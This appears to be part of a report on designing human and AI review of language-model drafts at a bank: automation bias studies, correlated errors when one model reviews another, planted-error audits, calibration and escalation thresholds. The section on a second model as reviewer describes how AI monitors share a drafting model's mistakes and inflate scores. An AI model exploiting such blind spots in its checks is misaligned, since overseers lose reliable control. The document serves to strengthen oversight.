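The experiment closest to the bank's complaint replies is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. On average they missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Depending on the draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to fix the error, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited, according to epocrates. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

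If the bank's reviewers also caught only a third of errors, and 2% of complaint replies were wrong, they would stop about 27 of the 80 wrong replies each month. Each error caught would take 12.5 hours of review, compared with about eight in the earlier estimate. The one-third figure is rough because it comes from twenty doctors and four errors, and the doctors had nothing real at stake. But more than a fifth of their drafts were wrong, which should have led them to expect errors more than they would in ordinary work.

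Training reviewers in the weaknesses of AI doesn't reliably stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice was sound.

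About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the errors. The group given flawed advice also had good advice on three cases, so the harm on the other three was probably larger than the average across all six. Because no group worked without ChatGPT, the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice, and the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

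An older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The suggestions were scores, not fluent text, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. Still, automation bias reduced even the most experienced readers' accuracy by more than a third.

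The format of a model's explanation also affects reviewers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared formats in a randomised experiment with radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most, whereas a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. This may be because a list contains no reasoning in which a reviewer could find a faulty step. The bank shouldn't rely too much on step-by-step reasoning, because a model can also write a convincing argument for a false reason.

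Review works much better on some tasks. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and a clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said, but omissions remained harder to find.

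These results suggest that reviewers do best when they know the right answer or can look it up quickly. For a refusal letter, the answer is in the decision record, so reviewers should be able to catch most errors if they open it. Complaint replies are harder to review because the right answer may depend on the customer's history, the bank's policy and a judgement about what is fair.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

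A reviewer can also reject or wrongly change an output that was right. To judge the net effect, researchers compare a person working with AI against each of them working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

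People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second result depended on which was better alone. The combination beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

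| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photos of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who knew birds could apparently tell when to ignore the AI, but people who were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews overruled it when it was right.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern holds for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular task. Combinations tended to do better when the person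 and the AI handled different parts of the work.

Most of these people were making decisions with AI advice, which differs from approving a finished letter. But the possibility of harmful corrections matters for any gate. Suppose a share e of outputs is wrong, reviewers catch and fix a share c of the errors, and they introduce an error into a share f of the correct outputs. Review reduces the number of errors only if

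e × c > (1 − e) × f

If 2% of letters are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, review reduces the total number of errors only if f, the share of correct letters that reviewers spoil, is below about 1%. If the bank's reviewers spoiled 3% of the 490 correct refusal letters, they would create about 15 new errors while looking for the ten existing ones. As models improve and e, the share of letters that are wrong, falls, f must be even lower.

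For this reason, the reviewer should send a faulty letter back with the problem marked rather than rewrite it herself. Someone should also check a sample of her rejections, because a bank that measures only how many errors reviewers catch will favour reviewers who reject too much.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

If people are unreliable checkers, requiring human review may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after surveying 41 policy documents, most of them proposed or enacted laws. He argues that nearly all the evidence shows people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the human reviewer, and when something goes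 wrong, the blame falls on a junior employee who had little chance of preventing it.

Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval. Green doesn't want governments to let the algorithm decide alone.

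Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are fallible but thinks institutions can be designed to compensate for this, as democracies are designed to guard against untrustworthy officials. He separates people who can influence a decision before it is made from people who check and correct it afterwards, since each group can lack competence or have bad incentives. His six principles include requiring justifications, limiting how long overseers serve, and having groups make decisions. The proposals are sensible, but Laux derives them from democratic theory and doesn't test whether they help overseers catch a larger share of errors. He also notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on people's biases towards algorithms.

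Regulators have accepted part of the criticism. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists "wrong assumptions" about overseers, including that they know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions. It suggests measures organisations can take to make oversight work, so it treats these failures as reasons to improve human oversight rather than abandon it.

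Green's first claim seems too broad for language model outputs. Many of the tools he discusses predict what someone will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't check a risk score against the outcome, which hasn't happened yet, but an employee can check a refusal letter against the recorded reasons. Reviews of speech-recognition notes also show that people can catch most errors under good conditions.

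His second claim is harder to answer. "A person reviews every letter" sounds reassuring in a board paper whether the reviewers catch 90% of errors or 10%. The bank can protect itself by adopting the evidence requirement, under which nobody may cite human review as a reason to approve a use case until the bank has measured the reviewers' catch rate on that task. If the catch rate is too low, and better tools and training don't raise it, the bank should stop using the model for that task.

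### A second model as reviewer

A language model can review 500 letters in minutes and doesn't get tired. If the first reviewer misses 30% of errors and a second one also misses 30%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 9% get through. This is correct only if the two miss errors independently. When both have the same miss rate m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss an error is:

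m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. With m at 30% and ρ at 0.5, the chance is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. For the ten wrong refusal letters in the example, that gives:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Wrong letters sent each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.9 |
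| 0.2 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.0 |

If the miss rates differ, the formula becomes m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). A person who misses 50% of the errors and a model that misses 20% would together miss 10% if their misses were independent, and 16% if their misses had a correlation of 0.3.

The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows only what a correlation of 0.77 would mean for review, because a wrong forecast is not the same as a missed error in a letter.

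Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models making more similar errors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying the reviewing model from another supplier is therefore worth doing but may help less than the bank expects.

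Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. The grading models gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. If a reviewing model shares the drafting model's misunderstanding of a lending term, it will approve the mistake.

Adding more models and taking a vote doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. A gate could use such disagreement better by sending a letter to a person whenever any model flags it, though this produces more false alarms. If three models each wrongly flagged 5% of the correct letters, independently of one another, a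 person would have to look at about 70 extra letters a month.

The bank can lower the correlation by having the second model list the reasons in the decision record without seeing the letter, rather than asking it whether the letter looks right. An ordinary program can then compare the lists. A human reviewer should likewise form her own view first, and she should finish her review before she sees the model's verdict, because automation bias can otherwise make her miss what the model missed.

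The bank can also measure the correlation directly. Suppose it prepares 100 wrong letters, and a person and a model each miss 30 of them. If 20 of the missed letters are the same for both, the correlation is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.52. Until it has such a figure, the bank should assume that a second model adds some protection, but not enough to replace the person who reviews refusal letters.

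### Keeping reviewers alert

A reviewer of refusal letters sees 49 correct letters for every wrong one, so she will learn to expect the next letter to be correct. Better models make this worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

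One remedy is to plant errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-rays of ordinary bags. The bank could add ten false letters a month to the 500 real ones. Reviewing them would take an extra 100 minutes and double the number of errors reviewers encounter. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a plausible reason that isn't in the record. A program must also stop the false letters from going out if a reviewer approves them.

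Dell'Acqua's result suggests that planted errors would make reviewers more careful, but it isn't a direct test of planting them. Planted errors are more certain to be useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 20 of 30 planted errors over three months, the best estimate of their catch rate is 67%, and the true rate is probably between about 47% and 83%. That is enough to tell a useful review from a useless one, but not to rank individual reviewers. The estimate applies only to the kinds of error the bank thought to plant.

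Planted errors can also reveal skipped steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation for hospital staff, participants detected or avoided a median of six of the eight planted hazards. But they completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the required double-check, which counting hazards alone would not have shown.

The evidence for rotating reviewers is weaker. The drop in blocked commands among Claude Code users after 50 or more prompts suggests limiting how many outputs someone reviews in a row. It doesn't show that moving people to another task restores their attention, and frequent rotation could put inexperienced people on difficult letters. A limit of 20 to 25 refusal letters a day, or about four hours of work, would be a reasonable starting point, but this is a guess, and the bank should test it with planted errors.

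Requiring reviewers to record reasons has a clear purpose, but there is little direct evidence that it works. A reviewer who must write down the reasons from the decision record has to open it, whereas she can tick a box without doing so. But she may start copying the reasons from the letter, so the system should collect her answer before it shows her the letter. The nearest evidence is from hospitals, where Zhao and colleagues found reports that training with reminders, continuing feedback and barcode-supported audits improved compliance with double-checking. Only four of the 14 studies they reviewed tested such remedies, however, and the results were inconsistent. Better compliance also doesn't prove that nurses made fewer errors.

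### A review procedure for each tier

Institutions can build on the State of Oregon's public guidance on documenting human review. Under this guidance, an agency has to specify what reviewers must check, who may review, and who gives final approval. Where appropriate, it also keeps a log of who reviewed what, which may be audited. For a low-risk internal use, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy references. Many agencies can use an approval step they already have, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, instead of creating a new log.

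Oregon's final test is whether the reviewer can honestly accept responsibility for the output and the blame if it is wrong. This makes somebody accountable but doesn't make the review independent. The person who requested the text can pass the test, and so can a confident reviewer who never opened the source. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* is more specific about sources and tells staff to check facts against original documents and official websites, but it too is written for the person using the tool.

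The bank could keep Oregon's headings and add requirements for independence in the higher tiers:

| Tier | Who reviews | What the reviewer does | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: meeting summaries | Nobody before use; someone outside the team checks a sample | Compares the sample with recordings | Errors found in the sample |
| 2: policy answers and refunds | A program; for answers, also the employee who uses them | The program tests the citation; the employee reads the quoted words | Failed checks and reported errors |
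| 3: complaint replies | A colleague who did not request the draft | Reads the complaint and account history first, then checks every fact and promise in the reply | Reviewer, verdict, and the reason for any rejection |
| 4: refusal reasons | A trained lending reviewer outside the team that runs the drafting system | Writes down the reasons from the decision record before seeing the letter | Her list, the documents she opened, the time taken and her verdict |

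The employee's check in tier 2 isn't independent review, since she wants an answer and is checking her own work. The bank accepts this because the harm is smaller and the quotation is in front of her.

For a refusal letter, the review would go like this:

1. The system shows the reviewer the factors that the scoring system recorded, but not the letter.
2. She selects the principal reasons and saves her list, which she can no longer change.
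3. The letter appears beside the list. She checks that every reason in the letter is on the list, that every reason on the list is in the letter, and that the wording is specific enough for the applicant to understand.
4. If everything matches, she approves the letter. If not, she rejects it and marks the problem, and the drafting team corrects it. A different reviewer checks the new version.
5. If the record doesn't support any clear reason, she escalates the case, because the refusal itself may be wrong.

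With the list beside the letter, she would spot an invented or missing reason in a few seconds. She would spend most of her ten minutes reading the record, which is the step a hurried reviewer would like to skip.

The reviewer's manager shouldn't judge her by how many letters she approves. The 30-day deadline for notifying applicants normally leaves time to correct a rejected letter. If letters reach her on day 29, she has the formal authority to reject them but will feel strong pressure not to.

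### When drafts arrive faster than people can review them

A review procedure that works for 500 letters may fail for 1,000. The best evidence comes from software companies, where a developer normally submits a change as a pull request and a colleague reviews it before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 in a study of 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had called for doubling their output with AI.

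The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

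The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without commenting. Reviewers evidently had a fixed amount of attention for careful review, and they quickly approved most of the extra work.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and follow-up fixes did not indicate a sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or much of the human review may never have caught many errors. There may also be damage that hasn't appeared yet, because many defects don't lead to reversals, and reversals are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

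Other studies also suggest that AI review doesn't simply free people's time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers of GitHub software projects reviewed about 10% more pull requests after adopting an AI reviewer, with about 14% more comments on each. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more changes. Developers may turn to AI review because they already have too much to read, so the survey can't show that AI review failed to help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code over time, even on changes with no sign of AI use.

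Developers can discover faulty code when it crashes, but a false reason in a refusal letter may never come to light, so the bank can't treat a low number of complaints as evidence that hurried review is working. Its rule should limit how many letters each reviewer handles per day and have the system hold the rest. Managers could then see the queue growing and add reviewers or reduce the number of drafts before reviewers start approving letters unread.

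## Deciding when to escalate

Every complaint reply is in tier 3, so the tier can't show which drafts need the most attention, or which should go past the ordinary reviewer to a specialist. For that, the bank needs triggers that move individual drafts to a stricter gate. A trigger can be based on a fact about the case, such as a threat to sue, or on an estimate of how likely the draft is to be wrong.

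### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger escalates an output whenever a stated fact is present, however accurate the draft seems. For complaint replies, the bank might use these:

| Trigger | What detects it | Why it applies even to a good draft |
|---|---|---|
| The customer seems vulnerable, for example after a bereavement | A person or a model that reads the complaint | A small mistake could do unusual harm |
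| The complaint threatens legal action | A word search and a model | The reply may become evidence |
| The reply offers more than $500 | An ordinary program | Somebody has to authorise the money |
| A statement about the account or bank policy has no source | An ordinary program | The reviewer can't check it |

A program can check a sum against a limit almost perfectly, but recognising a vulnerable customer takes judgement. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a language model that questions distressed customers and routes their cases. The model handed off more than 90% of the cases it should have (recall), and more than 90% of its handoffs were necessary (precision).

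If 100 of the bank's monthly complaints came from vulnerable customers, a trigger with 90% recall would miss ten of them. If loosening the trigger cut the misses to two but made half of the escalations unnecessary, staff would review about 100 extra complaints a month, which seems worthwhile.

Fixed triggers tend to accumulate because people add one after each incident and rarely remove any. The bank should count how often each trigger leads to a changed reply and remove those that almost never do, unless the law requires them.

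### The cost rule

Most drafts contain nothing that would set off a fixed trigger. For these, the bank can compare the cost of a review with the harm it would prevent. Let p be the probability that a draft is wrong, L the loss if the bank sends a wrong reply, c the cost of a review, and s the catch rate. Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the bank pays c and the expected loss falls to p(1 − s)L. Review is worthwhile when

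c + p(1 − s)L < pL, which simplifies to p > c / (sL)

Suppose that c is $6, L is $400 and s is 0.6. The threshold is then 6 / 240, or 2.5%. It moves as follows:

| Situation | c | L | s | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complaint | $6 | $400 | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| Reviewers catch half as many errors | $6 | $400 | 0.3 | 5% |
| Reviewers catch everything | $6 | $400 | 1 | 1.5% |
| An error would do ten times the harm | $6 | $4,000 | 0.6 | 0.25% |
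| A specialist reviews the draft | $30 | $400 | 0.9 | 8.3% |

In the second row, the bank would review fewer drafts because its reviewers are worse. The arithmetic is right, since each review prevents half as much harm for the same money. But the bank should first find out why its reviewers miss so much. Otherwise, it could use its own poor reviewing as a reason to review less.

The formula also omits the errors that reviewers add to correct drafts. If they add an equally damaging error to a fraction f of those drafts, the threshold becomes (c/L + f) / (s + f). When f is 1%, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 4.1%.

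On the original figures, the average complaint reply isn't worth reviewing. If 2% of the 4,000 replies are wrong, reviewing them all costs $24,000 a month and prevents $19,200 of harm. However, the bank is least sure of its $400 estimate for the harm from each wrong reply, and at $500 the cost and benefit would be equal. Because the result is this close and depends on a guess, the bank shouldn't drop its tier 3 gate, but it has good reason to look for the drafts where review is worth much more than average.

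The cost rule is a version of the one in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which covers pattern recognition systems that can decline to classify a doubtful case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed cost of rejection. Because that cost is fixed, abstaining can't lead to further losses, so Chow's rule corresponds to having a perfect reviewer. Setting s to 1 gives c/L, the 1.5% in the table.

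*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision under Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold p lies, so the bank doesn't need p's exact value. It should review a draft whether the chance of error is 10% or 30%. But probabilities for language models are always inexact estimates, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule isn't appropriate in that case.

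### Where the probability comes from

The easiest way to estimate p is to prompt the model for a confidence level with each answer. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, if a calibrated model gives 90% confidence for a set of answers, nine in ten of them are correct.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones. On the hardest version of a task about life expectancy, their stated confidence was 34% when the true probability was under 10%. This pattern makes it harder to use stated confidence to decide when to escalate, because confidence is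 most inflated on the cases that most need review.

Newer models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and random guessing with 25% confidence, the true chance of being right, scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a bank can't infer one from the other.

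A model's estimates of its own success can be badly wrong and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of resolving each. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. Yet a conjecture it resolved had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Open conjectures are far harder than complaint replies, and the model kept only those it thought it could probably resolve, so the size of its overestimate won't carry over to office work.

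If the model's stated confidence ranks drafts usefully, the bank can keep the ranking and replace the model's numbers with its own. It would group past drafts by stated confidence and count the errors in each group. If drafts with 95% confidence were wrong 8% of the time, the bank would use 8% as their error rate. It should also correct the count for errors that reviewers missed, by dividing by 0.6 if the catch rate is 0.6. The groups may still be too coarse for a threshold of 2.5%, because models tend to give round numbers. On the life-expectancy task, about 91% of the confidence figures from the models without extended reasoning were rounded.

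A second method is to generate several answers to the same request and check whether they agree. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY sampled at least ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. If the answers fall into several groups, the model is probably uncertain. But this method can't detect a hallucination when every answer has the same meaning. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share where this happened ranged from 39% on one test to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

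The BNY researchers also used the probabilities that a model assigns to each word or part of a word. These helped in many cases where the answers agreed, but were uninformative in many others. A separate classifier, a small statistical model trained on labelled examples to combine both signals, was the best or joint best method in 11 of 26 comparisons, and no method was best in all of them. The bank could readily train such a classifier because its reviewers already approve or reject 4,000 complaint replies a month. It should also include features of the complaint, such as the product and the number of earlier contacts, since these may predict errors better than signals from the model.

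### Letting the model decide

An institution might skip the estimate and tell the model to escalate when unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models in *Act or Escalate?*, using recorded human decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. To measure how cautious the models were, the researchers told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each case and found the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Neither size nor model family predicted the difference, so replacing one model with another could change how much work reaches the bank's specialists without anyone noticing.

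Telling models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation improved their choices if they also reasoned at length. Under Chow's rule, that ratio means escalating whenever the chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. A small Qwen model trained to work through the calculation made almost no mistakes, but its score fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, because it used a made-up figure instead.

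The calculation is one line of arithmetic, so an ordinary program should do it. A bank could also let the model request an escalation, but it shouldn't let the model cancel one.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes on the rest. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and the error rate among the answers. Conformal methods use labelled past cases to set such thresholds with a statistical guarantee. Much of this work on language has produced sets of candidate answers that probably include a good one, according to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026). Such a set is little help to a bank that has to send one letter, so a guaranteed error rate among the letters it sends is more useful.

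Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, obtained a guarantee of that sort for models that judge which of two texts is better. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Collect about 500 cases that people have already judged.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 99.9% confidence, and count how often the model disagrees with people above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, allowing for the small sample.
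4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound exceeds the rate you can tolerate.
5. Trust the model above the final threshold. Pass the other cases to a stronger model with its own threshold, and leave a case undecided if no model is confident enough.

With a target of 85% agreement on chatbot conversations, the method covered 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials, close to the guaranteed 90%. Using GPT-4's confidence without adjusting it covered 95% of cases but met the target in only 0.1% of trials.

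The guarantee covers only the average over all trusted cases, so any particular one can still be wrong. It also covers only agreement with the people who labelled the cases. If the bank's reviewers catch 60% of errors, a threshold based on their verdicts limits the errors they would notice, and the true error rate could be much higher.

A bank also needs a stricter target than 85%. To be 90% sure that at most 1% of unread replies are wrong, it would need about 230 trusted drafts in its labelled set with no errors among them, or about 390 with one error. Five hundred labelled drafts might just be enough, if specialists graded them carefully and most of the wrong drafts had low confidence scores from the model.

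Before collecting them, the bank can check whether its target is realistic. If a fraction μ of all drafts is wrong and the bank will accept at most α among those it sends unread, it must hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, as Kotte (2026) shows in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* With μ at 2% and α at 1%, this is about 1%, or 40 replies a month. That minimum assumes a perfect signal, so that all 40 are wrong. With a useless signal, the bank would have to hold back everything. For a task where the model is wrong 24% of the time and the target is 10%, even a perfect signal would leave nearly 16% for people.

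All of this assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where errors were more common than the target allowed, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. Jung and colleagues had better results when they set thresholds on texts from some chatbots and tested them on texts from others, but the conversations were of the same kind. A bank should probably expect a threshold to keep working if the mix of writing styles changes slightly, but not for a new product.

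A change in the mix of cases alone can push the error rate past its limit. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that a standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the proportions of different groups of questions. Setting a threshold for each group largely fixed this on one of their two benchmarks, but the share of questions the system answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. For the bank, the groups might be cards, mortgages and fraud. An average error rate of 1% could hide a 6% rate in mortgage complaints, and the bank would need a few hundred labelled mortgage complaints to find out.

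After a new model version, a new product or a sudden wave of complaints about one event, the bank should return to reviewing every reply until it has collected enough fresh labels.

### When escalations exceed the hours available

Reviewing 4,000 replies a month at five minutes each takes about 333 hours. Over 21 working days, that is about 190 replies a day, and two people who did nothing else for eight hours a day could review 192. With so little slack, one sick day or one busy Monday creates a backlog that takes months to clear.

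Suppose that the bank has a tested estimate of p and that its drafts fall into three groups (again, with invented numbers):

| Estimated p | Drafts a month | Wrong drafts | Harm prevented per $6 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 200 | 30 | $36.00 |
| 4% | 800 | 32 | $9.60 |
| 0.6% | 3,000 | 18 | $1.44 |

Reviewing the first two groups takes 83 hours and catches about 37 wrong replies. Reviewing the third group as well takes another 250 hours, costs $18,000 and catches about 11 more. If the bank has only 83 hours, it loses little by using them on the first 1,000 drafts. About 11 customers would still receive a wrong reply, so someone should openly accept this on the bank's behalf.

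With only 50 hours, the bank could review 600 of those 1,000 drafts. Reviewing them in order of arrival would catch about 22 errors, and reviewing the riskiest first would catch about 28. Where losses or review times differ, reviewers should start with the drafts that have the highest s × p × L per minute of review. Cases with a fixed trigger come before all of these.

Institutions should count reviewers' capacity by the day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that balancing people's work over a month does not ensure that it is balanced each day. Institutions should also ration the most skilled reviewers' time most tightly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) observes that a system that sends each case to whoever is most accurate would send everything to the best analyst, when she should see only the hardest cases.

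Escalating a draft also delays every draft behind it in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) counts this delay as part of the cost of escalating, so the best threshold depends on the backlog as well as the draft. In the bank's formula, c becomes c + d, where d is the cost of the delay to others. If d reaches $6 on a busy day, the threshold doubles to 5%. In the paper's simulations, accounting for the queue made a large difference when experts fell behind and none when they kept up. The simulations assumed that experts were always right, which favours escalating.

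A bank should be careful about raising the threshold automatically. Complaints often surge because something new has gone wrong, such as a failed software update, and a model that has never seen the problem will write worse drafts about it. An automatic rule would then relax the check just when the estimates of p were least reliable. The bank should never relax fixed triggers, but it could let the threshold rise to a ceiling that a manager has set in advance, say 5%. If the threshold would have to go higher, the bank should hold replies, bring in trained staff from other teams, or send customers a short acknowledgement that makes no promises.

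### Who receives an escalation

A trigger achieves nothing if the case lands in a shared inbox. Each one needs a named recipient with a deputy, a deadline, and a safe default, meaning what happens to the case while it waits:

| Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable customer | Specialist support lead | Same day | Stop any collection of debts or fees |
| Legal threat | A named lawyer | Two days | Acknowledge the complaint and keep all records |
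| Offer above $500 | Complaints manager | One day | Make no offer |
| Missing source | The reviewer who has the account file | Two days | Don't send the draft |
| Estimated p above the threshold | A trained reviewer | Two days | Don't send the draft |

When a reviewer misses a deadline, the case should go to their deputy. If the system treats silence as approval, cases will go through unreviewed whenever the reviewer is on holiday. Waiting for an answer isn't always safe either, so an agent that blocks stolen cards should by default block the card first and ask afterwards.

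The timing of an escalation may matter as much as the recipient. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. The company randomly chose some of them to supervise an AI agent that answered routine chats. Each chat had a designated supervisor, who took over if an algorithm flagged it or if she saw trouble herself. The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that people handled from the start:

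| Why a person took over | Chat length | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customers who came back within a week about the same issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm found a problem beyond the agent's ability | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The algorithm detected frustration | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| The supervisor stepped in first | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |

The algorithm tended to detect frustration late in the chat, when the customer was already angry. Supervisors then wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other escalations. The researchers think workers gave up on chats that seemed beyond repair. The company assigned workers at random, but the reasons for escalation were not randomised, and angry customers may simply be harder to satisfy. Still, the results favour letting staff escalate on their own judgement and using early triggers,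 such as a second contact about the same problem, rather than waiting for angry language.

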